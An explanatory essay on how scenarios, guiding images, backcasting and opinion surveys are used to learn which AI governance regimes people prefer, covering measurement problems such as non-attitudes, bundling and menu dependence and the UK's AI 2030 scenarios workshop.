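# Using scenarios and guiding images to find out which AI governance people want

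## Futures as options to choose between

AI governance is the set of laws, agencies, company rules and international agreements that people use to control how artificial intelligence (AI) is built and used. Much of what governments, campaigners and scholars propose does not exist yet. For example, no treaty caps the size of AI models, and no international body inspects data centres. Anyone who wants to know whether the public would like such arrangements has to describe a future in which they exist and ask people what they think of it, because there is no behaviour to observe yet. Futures researchers, governments, campaign groups and political scientists have all done this, with groups ranging from a small workshop to a national sample.

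A scenario describes a possible future state of the world, often with the path that led there. An option scenario is meant to let people say whether they want that future, however likely it is. Their answer is a stated preference, which is what they say they would choose rather than what others observe them choosing. Most scenarios were written for other purposes, and much confusion comes from reading a text written for one purpose as if it served another.

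### Three questions about the future

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sorted scenarios by what their user needs to know. Predictive scenarios cover what will happen, explorative scenarios what can happen, and normative scenarios how someone can reach a given target. The division follows an older one between probable, possible and preferable futures. FoAM's *scenario methods*, a practitioners' guide, lists Börjeson and colleagues' two subtypes of each. Predictive scenarios are either forecasts, which follow the likeliest development, or what-if scenarios, which follow the likely consequences of a specified event. Explorative scenarios are external when they concern forces outside the user's control and strategic when they concern the possible consequences of the user's own decisions. Normative scenarios are "preserving" if adjustments to the present system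 would reach the target, and "transforming" if the system itself prevents this.

The word "scenario" has never had a settled meaning. Börjeson and colleagues concede that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who helped invent the method in the 1960s, would not have called a forecast a scenario, but still include forecasts because practitioners do. *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), from the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, PBL, defines scenarios broadly enough to cover both possible and desirable futures, along with the developments that lead to each.

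Asking people which future they would prefer is a way of finding a target, and none of the typology's three questions quite covers that. A normative scenario starts from a "predefined target", so somebody has already decided what should happen and wants to know how to get there. In the literature that Börjeson and colleagues review, the closest approach is that of the sociologist Wendell Bell, who wanted futures researchers to evaluate possible futures against objective facts to find out what is objectively good. A researcher who uses option scenarios leaves the evaluation to the participants.

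A short invented example shows how much depends on the question.

> By 2034 the United States, China, the European Union and about twenty other countries have signed a binding treaty. Only one laboratory, which the signatories run together, may train AI models with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Inspectors may enter any large data centre. New models reach the public every few years, after long testing, and hospitals and universities get them first.

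This text can be used as a forecast, a stress test or an option. Someone who treats it as a forecast estimates its probability, which they might put at three per cent, and can check in 2034 whether they were right to doubt it. A chip maker or a health ministry that uses it as a stress test asks what the treaty would do to its investments and plans for that. A three per cent chance may be enough to justify some preparation, and the scenario fails only if it is incoherent or has no bearing on any decision. People who treat it as an option judge whether they would want to live in that world, preferably by comparing it with others. The scenario's probability is irrelevant to that judgement, and nothing that happens in 2034 can prove the judgement wrong. The answer can still be misleading, because a respondent may like the hospitals and not care about the treaty (the problem of bundling), or may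 have had no view until the interviewer asked (a pseudo-opinion).

The treaty in the example is close to one that the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) defined for *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), a set of scenarios written for stress-testing. The team listed 25 factors that might shape AI's development and kept nine, among them whether AI agents can speed up AI research threefold and whether at least twenty countries, including the United States, the EU and China, agree on binding limits. It treated each factor as a yes or a no, which gave 512 combinations. The team threw out those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into roughly ten typical futures, which it calls "not predictive".

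The team left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. It did so because it thought futures with misuse were more useful to policymakers, not because it thought the others unlikely. That is sensible for a stress test, but some people might want exactly the future that is missing, and a researcher who presented this set as options to choose between would never find out. In such a set, public opinion is also treated as a cause of the future, whereas research with option scenarios aims to measure it. CFG, for example, considered a "public backlash", in which over 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to shut AI progress down, as a factor that would make a treaty more probable.

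Teachers of futures methods often illustrate the same distinctions with a cone that widens from the present, with regions for possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures. In *Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today's Policy Discussions*, Lee (2025) describes a workshop at Georgetown University in which students and staff imagined AI futures of all four kinds and then drafted basic policies for each. Sorting futures this way separates what people want from what they expect, but it does not settle whose preferences define the preferable region.

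### Guiding images

Some images of the future guide people's work although no one has voted on them. The Dutch sociologist Fred Polak argued in the 1950s, in *The Image of the Future*, that a society's images of its future help determine whether it flourishes or declines. German researchers developed the narrower idea of a *Leitbild*, or guiding image, which is a shared picture of a future that people consider desirable and achievable, and that guides what they do now.

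The word *Leitbild* (guiding image) began in psychology. *Leitbilder. Systematisierungen und begriffliche Klärungen aus sozialwissenschaftlicher Perspektive* (Pardo-Puhlmann, Bischoff and Betz, 2016) traces it to Ludwig Klages, who argued early in the twentieth century that a skill such as handwriting needs an inner image of the movement to coordinate it. From the 1950s, sociologists used the term for images that whole groups share. It reached the study of technology chiefly through Meinolf Dierkes, Ute Hoffmann and Lutz Marz of the Social Science Research Center in Berlin, who published *Leitbild und Technik* in 1992. They wanted to explain how people from separate professions cooperate on a machine that nobody has built yet, and studied the histories of the diesel engine, the typewriter and the telephone.

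They credited the Leitbild with six functions, which Daniel (2021) sets out in detail in *Leitbilder der Künstlichen Intelligenz*. Three concern guidance (*Leit*). The Leitbild gives people a common goal by combining what they wish for with what they think feasible. It aligns their judgement, so that they assess results by similar standards even before they confer. It also substitutes for the rules and decision procedures that a new field still lacks. The other three concern the picture (*Bild*), which helps people think beyond inherited concepts, engages their feelings and will as well as their intellect, and connects people who otherwise have no ties. Dierkes applied the idea to AI in 1994, arguing that every advance in research, however far short of the forecasts, made the wishes behind AI look more realistic, and that these wishes then drove further research.

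It is doubtful whether guiding images (Leitbilder) steer technology. Hans Dieter Hellige, the theory's most persistent critic, studied time-sharing, which lets many users work on one computer at once, and found a variety of ideas that grew into comprehensive Leitbilder only over time. He accused the Berlin group of using a self-confirming procedure, saying that it never made clear how it found its Leitbilder and could not demonstrate their power. Schulz-Schaeffer (2012), in *Scenarios as Patterns of Orientation in Technology Development and Technology Assessment*, suspects that Leitbilder only appear to influence engineers' daily work because the story is told backwards from its outcome. He does accept that visions attract money, careers and political support. If that is right, a popular guiding image for AI could influence budgets and laws without settling what engineers should build.

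Much of the quarrel comes from using the word "Leitbild" for two things. In *Leitbilder in den Sozialwissenschaften*, Giesel (2007) reviewed more than 600 documents and minimally defined Leitbilder as socially shared ideas of a future that is wanted or worth wanting, attainable in principle, and to be brought about by action. She separates implicit from explicit Leitbilder. An implicit Leitbild already shapes what a group notices, thinks and does, often without the members being aware of it. It develops slowly as they interact, and nobody can create one on demand. An AI laboratory may well have one if everyone there takes for granted that the next model must be more general than the last. An explicit Leitbild is a deliberate statement, such as a mission or a national strategy's formula of "trustworthy AI", that its writers hope will shape later conduct.

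Giesel's distinction limits what a survey or workshop can show. When participants work out a desirable future together, she calls the result a consensus on a future to pursue. She uses the term implicit Leitbild only once the image has become part of people's habits, and she entirely excludes images that an outside authority imposes. A vote for a statement about AI therefore shows that voters agree with an explicit Leitbild, but not that they live by it. Finding out what they do live by takes a different kind of work, such as Daniel's search through experts' comments.

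A guiding image also contains much less than a scenario. Schulz-Schaeffer illustrates this with a 1991 article by Mark Weiser, then head of the computer science laboratory at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Weiser's vision was "ubiquitous computing", and it consisted of hardly more than those two words. His scenario follows a woman called Sal through her morning. Her alarm clock senses that she is waking and offers coffee, her lost garage-door manual beeps until she finds it, and at the office she and a colleague can see each other's location and screen. Because the scenario is so specific, a reader who supports ubiquitous computing may still object to the location detector. Guiding images gather wider support partly because each supporter can fill in the details. The innovation researcher Frans Berkhout calls visions "bids" for allies and thinks they need this looseness to succeed,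 according to the summary of his argument in Quist's *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (2007). If people vote on guiding images, a large majority for a vague one may therefore include people who want incompatible things.

People have to believe that they can reach the future in a Leitbild, whereas a utopia may describe a perfect society with no way to get there. Quist reports that the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis, after studying utopian writing since the early Renaissance, concluded that he would not want to live in any of the societies it described, because they left too little room for personal freedom and difference. His compatriot Marius de Geus would keep ecological utopias as a compass, without taking them literally. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, warns that debate about AI swings between paradise and catastrophe and neglects the many possibilities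 in between. Asking people to choose between those two extremes would reveal little about what they want, since almost everyone would choose paradise.

### Working back from a chosen future

Backcasting means choosing a desired future first and then working back to the steps that would bring it about. It grew out of a dispute with electricity planners, who in the 1970s projected past growth in demand forward and concluded that the world needed many more large power stations. The American energy analyst Amory Lovins replied in 1976 that future demand depended mainly on current policy, so planners would do better to describe a desirable energy system and ask which policies led there. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method in 1982 and, in *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990), proposed it for changes 20 to 100 years ahead.

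Robinson's version has six steps. Suppose a ministry wants a world where, by 2040, an outside body inspects every very large training run, the long computation that produces an AI model.

1. Determine the objectives: what the study is for and which question it should answer.
2. Turn them into goals, targets and constraints. Here the target might be inspection of every run above a set size, and a constraint might be that hospitals keep access to the models.
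3. Describe the present system: who owns the large data centres, and what regulators can already see.
4. Specify the outside conditions that the study takes as given, such as the growth of chip production or relations between Washington and Beijing.
5. Construct the scenario. Inspection in 2040 might need a treaty by 2036, which might need an agreed way of measuring training runs by 2032, which might need pilot inspections in a few countries before 2030.
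6. Analyse the consequences, economic, social and political, and go back to the scenario if they turn out inconsistent or unacceptable.

Robinson meant the result to show how feasible different futures were and what each would entail, not to serve as a blueprint. Backcasters can also start from a future they dread and look for the points at which people could still avoid it. One of Lee's Georgetown workshops came close to that. Participants were given, rather than chose, one of four story lines running to 2049 (growth, collapse, continuation or transformation) and plotted when a policy, such as a ban on deepfakes in political advertising, would have to take effect.

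The six steps don't specify who picks the goal. From 1992 on, researchers in the Netherlands opened backcasting to companies, public interest groups and other outsiders, but officials had sometimes already picked the goal. The government's Sustainable Technology Development programme set a horizon of forty years and a target of a twentyfold gain in environmental efficiency, and obtained approval from key people in the ministries and some leading industries, before its individual studies began. Participants in such a study can show which means they favour, but their cooperation isn't evidence that they would have chosen the goal.

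By 2003 Robinson had changed his mind about this. He argued that the desired future should emerge from the exercise rather than be fixed in advance, and he called this approach second-generation backcasting. Quist describes its use in the Georgia Basin in western Canada, where residents assembled futures for their region with a computer model. The model showed the consequences of their choices, and the residents judged how desirable these were and revised their choices until the outcome suited them better. They therefore formed their preferences during the exercise, after seeing what their first choices would lead to. But they could choose only among futures the model could represent, so its builders also influenced the result.

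### Regimes, pathways and what exists

Option scenarios about AI usually offer a choice of institutions, unlike those about energy or rivers. A governance regime is the whole arrangement for governing AI: who decides, at what level, with what powers and for what purpose. A transition pathway is the sequence of steps and institutions leading from today to a given future. Five regimes recur in these scenarios, and as of December 2026 only one of them plainly exists.

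One option is industry self-regulation, under which companies set their own limits and check their own compliance. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that define levels of danger and the precautions required at each, and several have made voluntary promises to governments. A well-known weakness is that companies may not keep to their own limits. CFG considered a leading company that crosses one of its own thresholds without the required safeguards. In theory the company should have to pause, but CFG found it uncertain whether it would.

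Under a licensing system, developers would need permission from a national agency before training or releasing a powerful model, and the agency could refuse. A general licence for frontier models, the most capable of their time, is still a proposal, but parts of the idea exist. The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on the makers of large general-purpose models but does not require a licence to train them. China comes closer, since providers of many generative AI services must register with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. The United States controls hardware by licensing exports of advanced chips.

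An international inspectorate would independently check that AI developers everywhere kept to common limits, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material. No such inspectorate exists for AI, though some governments run institutes that test new models. These institutes depend largely on developers' cooperation and have no right to enter data centres abroad.

A joint research laboratory would pool the money, computers and scientists of several states. Advocates call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The European Commission has used the comparison for its own research and computing programmes, but no group of states has moved the development of frontier models into a shared laboratory. Proposals differ on whether the laboratory would compete with private companies or replace them, so people asked about a "CERN for AI" may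 have quite different regimes in mind.

A pause would stop the training of models above some level, for a fixed time or until developers met certain conditions. Campaigners have called for one since 2023, but no government has imposed one. CFG's hypothetical treaty could forbid such training altogether, but no treaty like it is in force.

Regimes are easy to confuse with pathways, because the same institution can be the destination in one scenario and a stage in another. A pause may be the future that a respondent wants, or only the interval in which states build an inspectorate. The route also matters. National licensing could lead to an inspectorate through years of treaty-making, or governments could set one up in a hurry after a disaster, and someone who likes the inspectorate may reject the second route. If a scenario describes only the end state, respondents can't choose between routes.

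Researchers have put such futures to people in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they fix beforehand.

| Kind of study | What participants receive | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of ready-made scenarios | Several finished futures, such as those the UK government wrote for 2030 | Discuss them and say what they welcome or fear |
| Future-writing workshops | A topic, a date and some prompts | Write the futures themselves, sometimes with steps leading back to the present |
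| Guiding-image exercises | Short statements of a desirable AI future, or a request to draft one | Draft, endorse or vote |
| Expert panels | A list of possible developments | Rate how desirable and how likely each one is, often over several rounds |
| Polls on governance | A few regimes in a sentence or two each | Pick one, or say how far they support each |
| Conjoint experiments | Pairs of regimes whose features vary at random | Choose one from each pair |
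| Tests outside AI | Descriptions of other institutions or technologies that nobody has built yet | State a preference, which researchers then probe or compare with later views |

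## Why preferences about institutions that do not exist are hard to measure

A person who tells a pollster that they want an international AI inspectorate may already have had that preference, or may have formed it in the few seconds between hearing the question and answering it. Much of the research on surveys since the 1960s suggests that people form their answers on the spot, at least on subjects they seldom think about, and few people have spent much time thinking about institutions that don't exist. Pollsters still usually write as if respondents already had the preferences they report.

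### Reporting a view or building one

The political scientist Philip Converse started the argument in 1964 with data from American voters who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. As Smith (1981) explains in *Nonattitudes*, the totals for and against hardly moved between interviews, yet many individuals changed sides. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the four-year match should have been weaker. Converse proposed that the sample contained one group with firm opinions that never changed and another with no opinions, whose members picked answers more or less at random, out of politeness or to hide their ignorance. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

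The theory can be tested because it implies that anyone who switched sides between the first and second interviews belongs to the group without opinions, so their answers in the second and third interviews should be unrelated. For a question on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, Converse's model predicted the figures almost perfectly. It fitted the other questions less well, which suggests that a few people had really changed their minds.

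Random answers pull a poll towards an even split. Suppose that 30 of 100 respondents have a view on an AI inspectorate and 24 of those 30 want one, while the other 70 answer yes or no at random. The poll will show about 59 per cent in favour, although 80 per cent of the people with a view want an inspectorate.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most people, even those without a settled opinion on an issue, have many "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side, and that these often conflict. People answer a survey question from the few considerations it brings to mind, especially any that the questionnaire or the news has just made prominent. This accounts for why answers are unstable. When interviewers put two policy questions to the same Americans twice in 1980, six months apart, only 45 to 55 per cent gave the same answer both times,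 and about 30 per cent would have done so by chance. It also accounts for the effect of question order, which random answering can't explain. In a Cold War experiment, 37 per cent of respondents would let communist reporters into the United States, but 73 per cent would do so when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, presumably because the earlier question had made people think about fairness.

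Even people with strong feelings seem to construct their answers when asked. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments in which equivalent ways of asking produced different preferences. In one, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67 per cent took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. The researchers argue that choosing encourages people to go by the most important feature, which is easy to do and justify, whereas filling in a number makes them trade one feature against another. A poll that asks people to choose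 between a safe AI regime and a fast one may therefore find much more support for safety than a poll that asks how much growth they would give up for it.

### What a constructed preference is worth

Slovic still sees value in constructed preferences. People construct their preferences as they go when they choose careers, homes and surgical treatments, and a patient's decision still counts if the patient reached it in the consulting room. Slovic holds that quite different justifications for a choice can be equally legitimate if people have derived them thoughtfully. But as the philosopher Douglas MacLean argued about informed consent, a doctor whose way of presenting the options helps to form a patient's preference has to take care not to dominate it. People who write scenarios for the public can influence preferences in much the same way, so they need to take similar care.

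People can also hold a firm value without knowing how to express it in the form a survey requires. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes an experiment on how serious a loss to society different causes of death are. One group compared each death with a loss of $1,000,000 and another with a loss of $10,000. The multipliers the two groups gave were almost identical (0.91 and 0.89 for a death from alcohol), and across 34 causes they correlated at 0.94. People agreed closely on which deaths were worse, but the dollar values their answers implied differed by a factor of a hundred. Similarly, someone may be sure that a few companies should not control AI but have no idea whether that calls for a licensing agency or a joint laboratory. Gregory and colleagues concluded that people who design such surveys should work as architects who help respondents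 build a defensible answer, not as archaeologists who uncover one.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary political opinions are stable. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, attributed the apparent instability to the questions, since a single question measures an opinion badly. When they averaged the answers to many questions on one broad area, such as government involvement in the economy, they found stable preferences that also helped to predict how people voted for president. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, replied that averaging doesn't reveal stable views in everyone. In an American panel from 1972 and 1976, using four economic questions instead of one raised the average correlation between the two interviews from 0.43 to 0.61. The correlation was 0.88 among people who knew, on all four issues,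 which presidential candidate was the more liberal, but only 0.36 among people who knew this on none of them. They estimate that only 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Yet *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, an analysis of panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, found surprisingly stable preferences in all three periods, including among less sophisticated voters.

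Both sides of this dispute give reason for caution about AI regimes. Ansolabehere and colleagues found stable opinions on broad areas, so people may consistently want more control over technology companies without having a lasting view on any one institution. And if stable opinions depend on knowing where the parties stand, voters can't form them about a joint AI laboratory when no party has taken a position on it.

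People can still have a considered and stable preference for an institution that does not exist, but four features of how researchers ask about it can make that preference hard to recognise.

### Bundling

A scenario combines many features, so people's choice between scenarios does not show which feature they wanted. This problem is called bundling. Suppose that 100 people read two scenarios. In the first, an international body governs AI, development is slow and everyone shares the gains. In the second, a national agency governs AI, development is fast and a few companies keep the gains. Seventy people choose the first scenario, and a newspaper reports that 70 per cent want international control of AI. The report may be wrong, because some of the 70 may have chosen the scenario for its slow development or shared gains.

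The table shows four electorates that would all produce this result. The last column gives their answers to a more useful question, whose two options differ only in the governing body. In both options, development is slow and the gains are shared.

| What people care about | Choose the first scenario | International or national body, all else equal |
|---|---|---|
| 70 care only about sharing the gains; 30 care only about fast development | 70 | All 100 indifferent |
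| 70 care only about having an international body; 30 care only about fast development | 70 | 70 international, 30 indifferent |
| 25 care only about an international body, 25 only about slow development, 20 only about sharing; 30 care only about fast development | 70 | 25 international, 75 indifferent |
| All 100 would rather have a national agency, but 70 care more about sharing the gains | 70 | All 100 national |

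In the last case, suppose each of the 70 people values shared gains at +3, slow development at +1 and an international body at −2, each compared with its alternative. The first scenario then beats the second by 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 points, so they choose it despite the international body. If they could have slow development and shared gains under a national agency, they would score that combination at 4 and prefer it. The other 30 people might value the same three features at +1, −1 and −2. For them the first scenario loses by 2 points, so they choose the second. The newspaper has therefore reported 70 per cent support for an international body that all 100 people value at −2.

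Three features with two settings each make eight possible regimes, which can form 28 pairs. The respondents judged one pair. Their choice shows only that the values they placed on the three features added up to more than zero for 70 people. Even this assumes that the values can be added, which may be wrong, since someone might trust a promise to share the gains only if an international body enforces it.

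Asking people for their reasons is of limited help. Gregory and colleagues report that people who judge a complicated option as a whole typically use fewer of its features than they say they do, and don't notice that they have simplified. They recommend asking people to judge the parts separately, then combining those judgements. Conjoint experiments also aim to find out how much each feature matters, but do so by varying the features at random.

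Scenario writers may not notice the bundling either. Converse argued that politicians first combine positions for practical reasons, such as keeping the loyalty of a group of voters, and later come to see the combination as natural. Many scenarios may pair slow development with international control for a similar reason, although a single country could slow down its own companies and an international laboratory could develop AI quickly.

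### Mixing value with feasibility

People may also reject a regime they like because they don't believe it would work. Suppose that regime A, a global treaty with inspections, is worth 10 to someone who gives it a 0.3 chance of working. Regime B, national licensing, is worth 5 to the same person, who gives it a 0.8 chance. If failure is worth nothing, the expected values are:

- A: 0.3 × 10 = 3
- B: 0.8 × 5 = 4

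The person picks B even though they would prefer a world with A. They would switch if they came to think A had more than a 0.4 chance of succeeding, so news of a better way to inspect data centres could change their answer without changing what they want. They would also pick A if a failed treaty left cooperation worth 2, because A would then be worth 3 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4.

A poll can mix the two kinds of judgement without anyone noticing, because respondents interpret the question differently. Suppose 100 people all hold the values and beliefs above. Forty assume that each regime works and choose A. The other 60 allow for failure and choose B. The pollster reports that a majority favours national licensing, although all 100 people would rather live under a working treaty.

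The form of the question may also affect how much weight people give to desirability and likelihood. Slovic describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino with two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. People chose the two about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 per cent put a higher price on the long shot, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet. People gave more weight to the probabilities when choosing and to the payoffs when pricing. By analogy, they might favour the more feasible regime when choosing between regimes, and the more ambitious one when saying how much each is worth. The analogy is loose, because part of the effect comes from stating both prices and payoffs in money. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and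 dinners, these reversals between choice and price fell from 41 to 24 per cent. Asking separately how desirable and how likely each regime is avoids having to infer one judgement from the other.

### Menu dependence

Support for an option can change when the alternatives change, even if everyone's preferences stay the same. This is called menu dependence. Suppose 40 out of 100 people choose an international inspectorate, 35 choose national licensing and 25 choose industry self-regulation. The pollster then adds a joint international laboratory, which 15 of the inspectorate's supporters prefer. The inspectorate drops to 25 and national licensing now leads, although nobody has changed their ranking of the original three. The same 40 people still want some form of international control, but they are now split between two options.

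If people's rankings are fixed, adding a new option to a poll can reduce support for the old ones but cannot increase it. Suppose 100 people choose self-regulation over licensing by 55 to 45. The pollster then adds a permanent ban on advanced AI, and 40 choose self-regulation, 52 choose licensing and 8 choose the ban. At least seven people have switched from self-regulation to licensing, so their preference between the two depended on what else was on the list. Licensing may have looked like the moderate choice once the ban was added.

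Slovic attributes such shifts to people looking for a reason to choose something and finding different reasons in different contexts. Carlson and Bond (2006) note that even seemingly trivial differences in context can dramatically alter the preferences people report. A pollster can detect vote-splitting by asking respondents to rank all the options, but respondents may still rank the other options differently when the ban is on the list. Detecting that requires giving one random half of the sample a list with the ban and the other half a list without it.

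### Filling in the missing detail

A description such as "an international agency that sets safety rules for AI" leaves out who appoints its head, whether China and the United States can veto its decisions, and what happens to a company that refuses inspection. Respondents fill in these details from institutions they know.

When surveys ask about fictitious or unfamiliar laws, some people guess what the law would do and give an opinion on that. Smith reports that in a study by George Bishop and colleagues in the Cincinnati area, 33 per cent of respondents took sides on a fictitious Act. Smith also discusses the Monetary Control Act, a real but very obscure law on bank regulation. Many respondents seem to have guessed from its name that it would curb inflation, and supported it for that reason. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, likewise found that Britons who gave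 opinions on imaginary issues worked out what the question probably meant and answered in line with their party loyalties and the political debates of the time, rather than at random. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give such opinions, but people who knew more about politics were less likely to.

Respondents have much more to base an opinion on when a question names a politician. In a YouGov poll reported in Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, only 18 per cent of Britons took a side on that fictitious Act, and they divided evenly. When the *Washington Post* told Americans in 1995 that President Clinton wanted to repeal it, 43 per cent gave an opinion, with Democrats agreeing and Republicans disagreeing, according to Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion*. The difference between 18 and 43 per cent partly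 reflects different countries and decades, but the party split is hard to explain without Clinton's name.

The obvious model for an international AI agency is the United Nations. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 trust the UN and 40 don't, and that 80 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second support the agency. Total support is 48 + 12 = 60. Then a scandal unconnected with AI reduces the number who trust the UN to 40. If the rates of support within each group stay the same, the total becomes 32 + 18 = 50. Support has fallen by ten points, although nobody has learned anything about the agency or about AI. Support for a national licensing agency could rise or fall in the same way as people's trust in their own government changes.

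Research on AI gives some support to this suspicion. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) links support to trust, perceived risk and the credibility of institutions, and finds that people's willingness to endorse intervention depends more on how well they think institutions perform than on exposure alone. These links don't prove that respondents are ignoring the proposal, because the same governments would probably run a new agency, which makes their record relevant evidence about it. But a researcher needs to know how much of the answer concerns the new agency itself. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers one way to check, because respondents stated before the experiment whether their country should work with others to solve global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. If that general attitude explains all the support for an international regime,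 the regime's description had no effect of its own.

Adding detail only partly solves this problem. Gregory and colleagues cite evidence that people give a minor feature extra weight when researchers describe it clearly for every option but describe other features incompletely. If researchers give a budget for every regime but describe the appeals procedure for only some, respondents may judge the regimes mainly on cost.

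### Four tests

Four tests help to distinguish a considered preference from a pseudo-opinion: whether the answer survives information, rewording and time, and whether it predicts behaviour.

In the test of information, researchers give people facts and arguments about the regime and ask again. A change of mind can be reasonable, as when someone withdraws their support after learning that an agency would have no power to inspect anything. But it is evidence against the first answer as a measure of what people want, and the second answer then needs the same test. If a further balanced set of arguments reverses that answer too, people are probably still answering from whatever they heard last.

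Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on things that should make no difference. Gregory and colleagues note that a valid measure has to stay the same when such things change. The order of questions or a new name for the same agency, for example, should not alter how much people want it. To test this, the researcher has to give different versions to random parts of the sample. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used data from an American survey that called the technology "robots/AIs", "LLMs" and "chatbots" in different places, and presents this variety as a strength. Using several terms may keep one odd word from influencing every answer, but it cannot show how any single term affects the answers. An explicit "don't know" option is also worth testing every time. Smith reports that offering one typically raises the share of people who give that answer by 20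 to 25 percentage points.

To test whether an answer is stable, researchers have to interview the same people again. Two polls that both show 60 per cent support are weak evidence of stability, because many of Converse's voters changed sides while the totals stayed the same. With only two interviews, researchers can't tell a real change of mind from a random change in answers, so three are better, and several questions about the regime are better than one.

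Behaviour is the hardest test to apply because the institution does not exist, so researchers can only look at what people do to bring it about, such as voting for a candidate who promises it, signing a petition or giving money. Saying that one would pay is not enough. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that the dollar figures people put on public issues are better understood as expressions of attitude than as economic preferences. Inaction is also ambiguous, because people may want a treaty very much but see nothing they can do about it.

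How strictly to apply the tests depends on the survey's purpose. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, proposed a "building code" for surveys of this kind and held that it should differ depending on whether the aim is to design something or to predict something. A pollster forecasting a referendum on an AI treaty should name the politicians who back it, because their names will sway real voters too, but a ministry deciding what kind of treaty to negotiate should leave the names out.

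## Citizens judging ready-made scenarios

A government that has written AI scenarios for its own planning can also show them to citizens and ask which one they would rather live in. The five futures in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) were used in both ways. Officials wrote them quickly in 2023 for the AI safety summit that Britain hosted that November, and a research company discussed them with 32 members of the public. The participants preferred the future in which AI turns out to be a disappointment, largely because of how the office had written the other four.

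### Five futures with no new policy

The office consulted more than 70 experts from companies, universities and government departments. It listed 27 things about AI that were both important and hard to predict, then grouped them into five "critical uncertainties":

- Capability: how many kinds of goal AI systems can achieve, and whether they can act in the physical world.
- Ownership, access and constraints: who controls the systems, who can get hold of them, and whether chips, data or money run short.
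- Safety: whether developers understand their systems and can keep them behaving as intended.
- Level and distribution of use: how widely people and businesses use AI, and what this does to education and jobs.
- Geopolitical context: whether states cooperate or come into conflict.

The office described two extreme outcomes in 2030 for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It discarded those that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts then voted to help pick five that were diverse and interesting enough to write up as stories, so citizens never saw the other eight. The office scored each of the five scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on factors such as access, where 5 means that almost anyone can obtain and adapt powerful systems and 1 means that a few large companies control them.

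| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful but erratic open-source models cause serious accidents, and people misuse them | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Businesses automate work with capable, specialised systems and profit from it; the public turns against AI | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
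| AI "Wild West" | Many actors, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and criminals have tools made for them | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Highly capable systems spread through the economy, and one may be too general for anyone to evaluate fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress slows, investors look elsewhere and people make patchy use of AI | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

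All five are policy-off scenarios, meaning the office wrote them assuming that the UK government takes no new action. It did this so that officials could use them to test what a new law would achieve. If a scenario already contained a licensing agency, for example, officials could not use it to see what difference the agency makes.

The Government Office for Science deliberately left out any largely happy scenario. Its scenarios assumed no government action, and most of the experts thought that government would have to act before AI's benefits could outweigh its risks. The office did print a separate "vision" of a positive future, with better public services, faster science and shorter working hours, but this was a list of possible benefits without scores or a storyline. The office also conceded that a government that does nothing until 2030 is implausible. It advised ministries to write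 their own preferred future and use backcasting to plan a route to it.

The five scenarios leave out only the British government's policy, so other countries' behaviour can still vary, but none scores above 3 for global cooperation. Someone who wanted strong international control of AI or strict national regulation could not have chosen a scenario that offered it.

### What the 32 people did

The research company, Thinks, recruited people with varied backgrounds and opinions about AI in three locations. Each attended two workshops, the first in person and the second online. At the first, facilitators asked participants what they already knew and how important four factors were for the future of AI in the UK: safety, capability, use and constraints. They then went through summaries of the five scenarios, along with other prompts, and discussed the opportunities, risks and plausibility of each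 scenario. Afterwards, participants reconsidered the four factors. At the second, they reviewed the researchers' analysis of the first workshop, chose the most important risks and opportunities, and discussed who should act on them and how.

In the scenarios, the factor "constraints" meant things like a shortage of data or computing power. For the workshops, the researchers added stricter regulation and stronger laws to the definition, because participants otherwise could not have discussed them in that part of the exercise. This was a sensible change, but the term now covered two different things. A person who wants more constraints may want Parliament to pass a law, or may want computing power to be scarce.

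Two other definitions, those of safety and capability, overlapped. Facilitators described a safer system as one less likely to make mistakes, and a more capable system as a more accurate one. Fewer mistakes therefore counted towards both, although participants had to say whether safety or capability mattered more.

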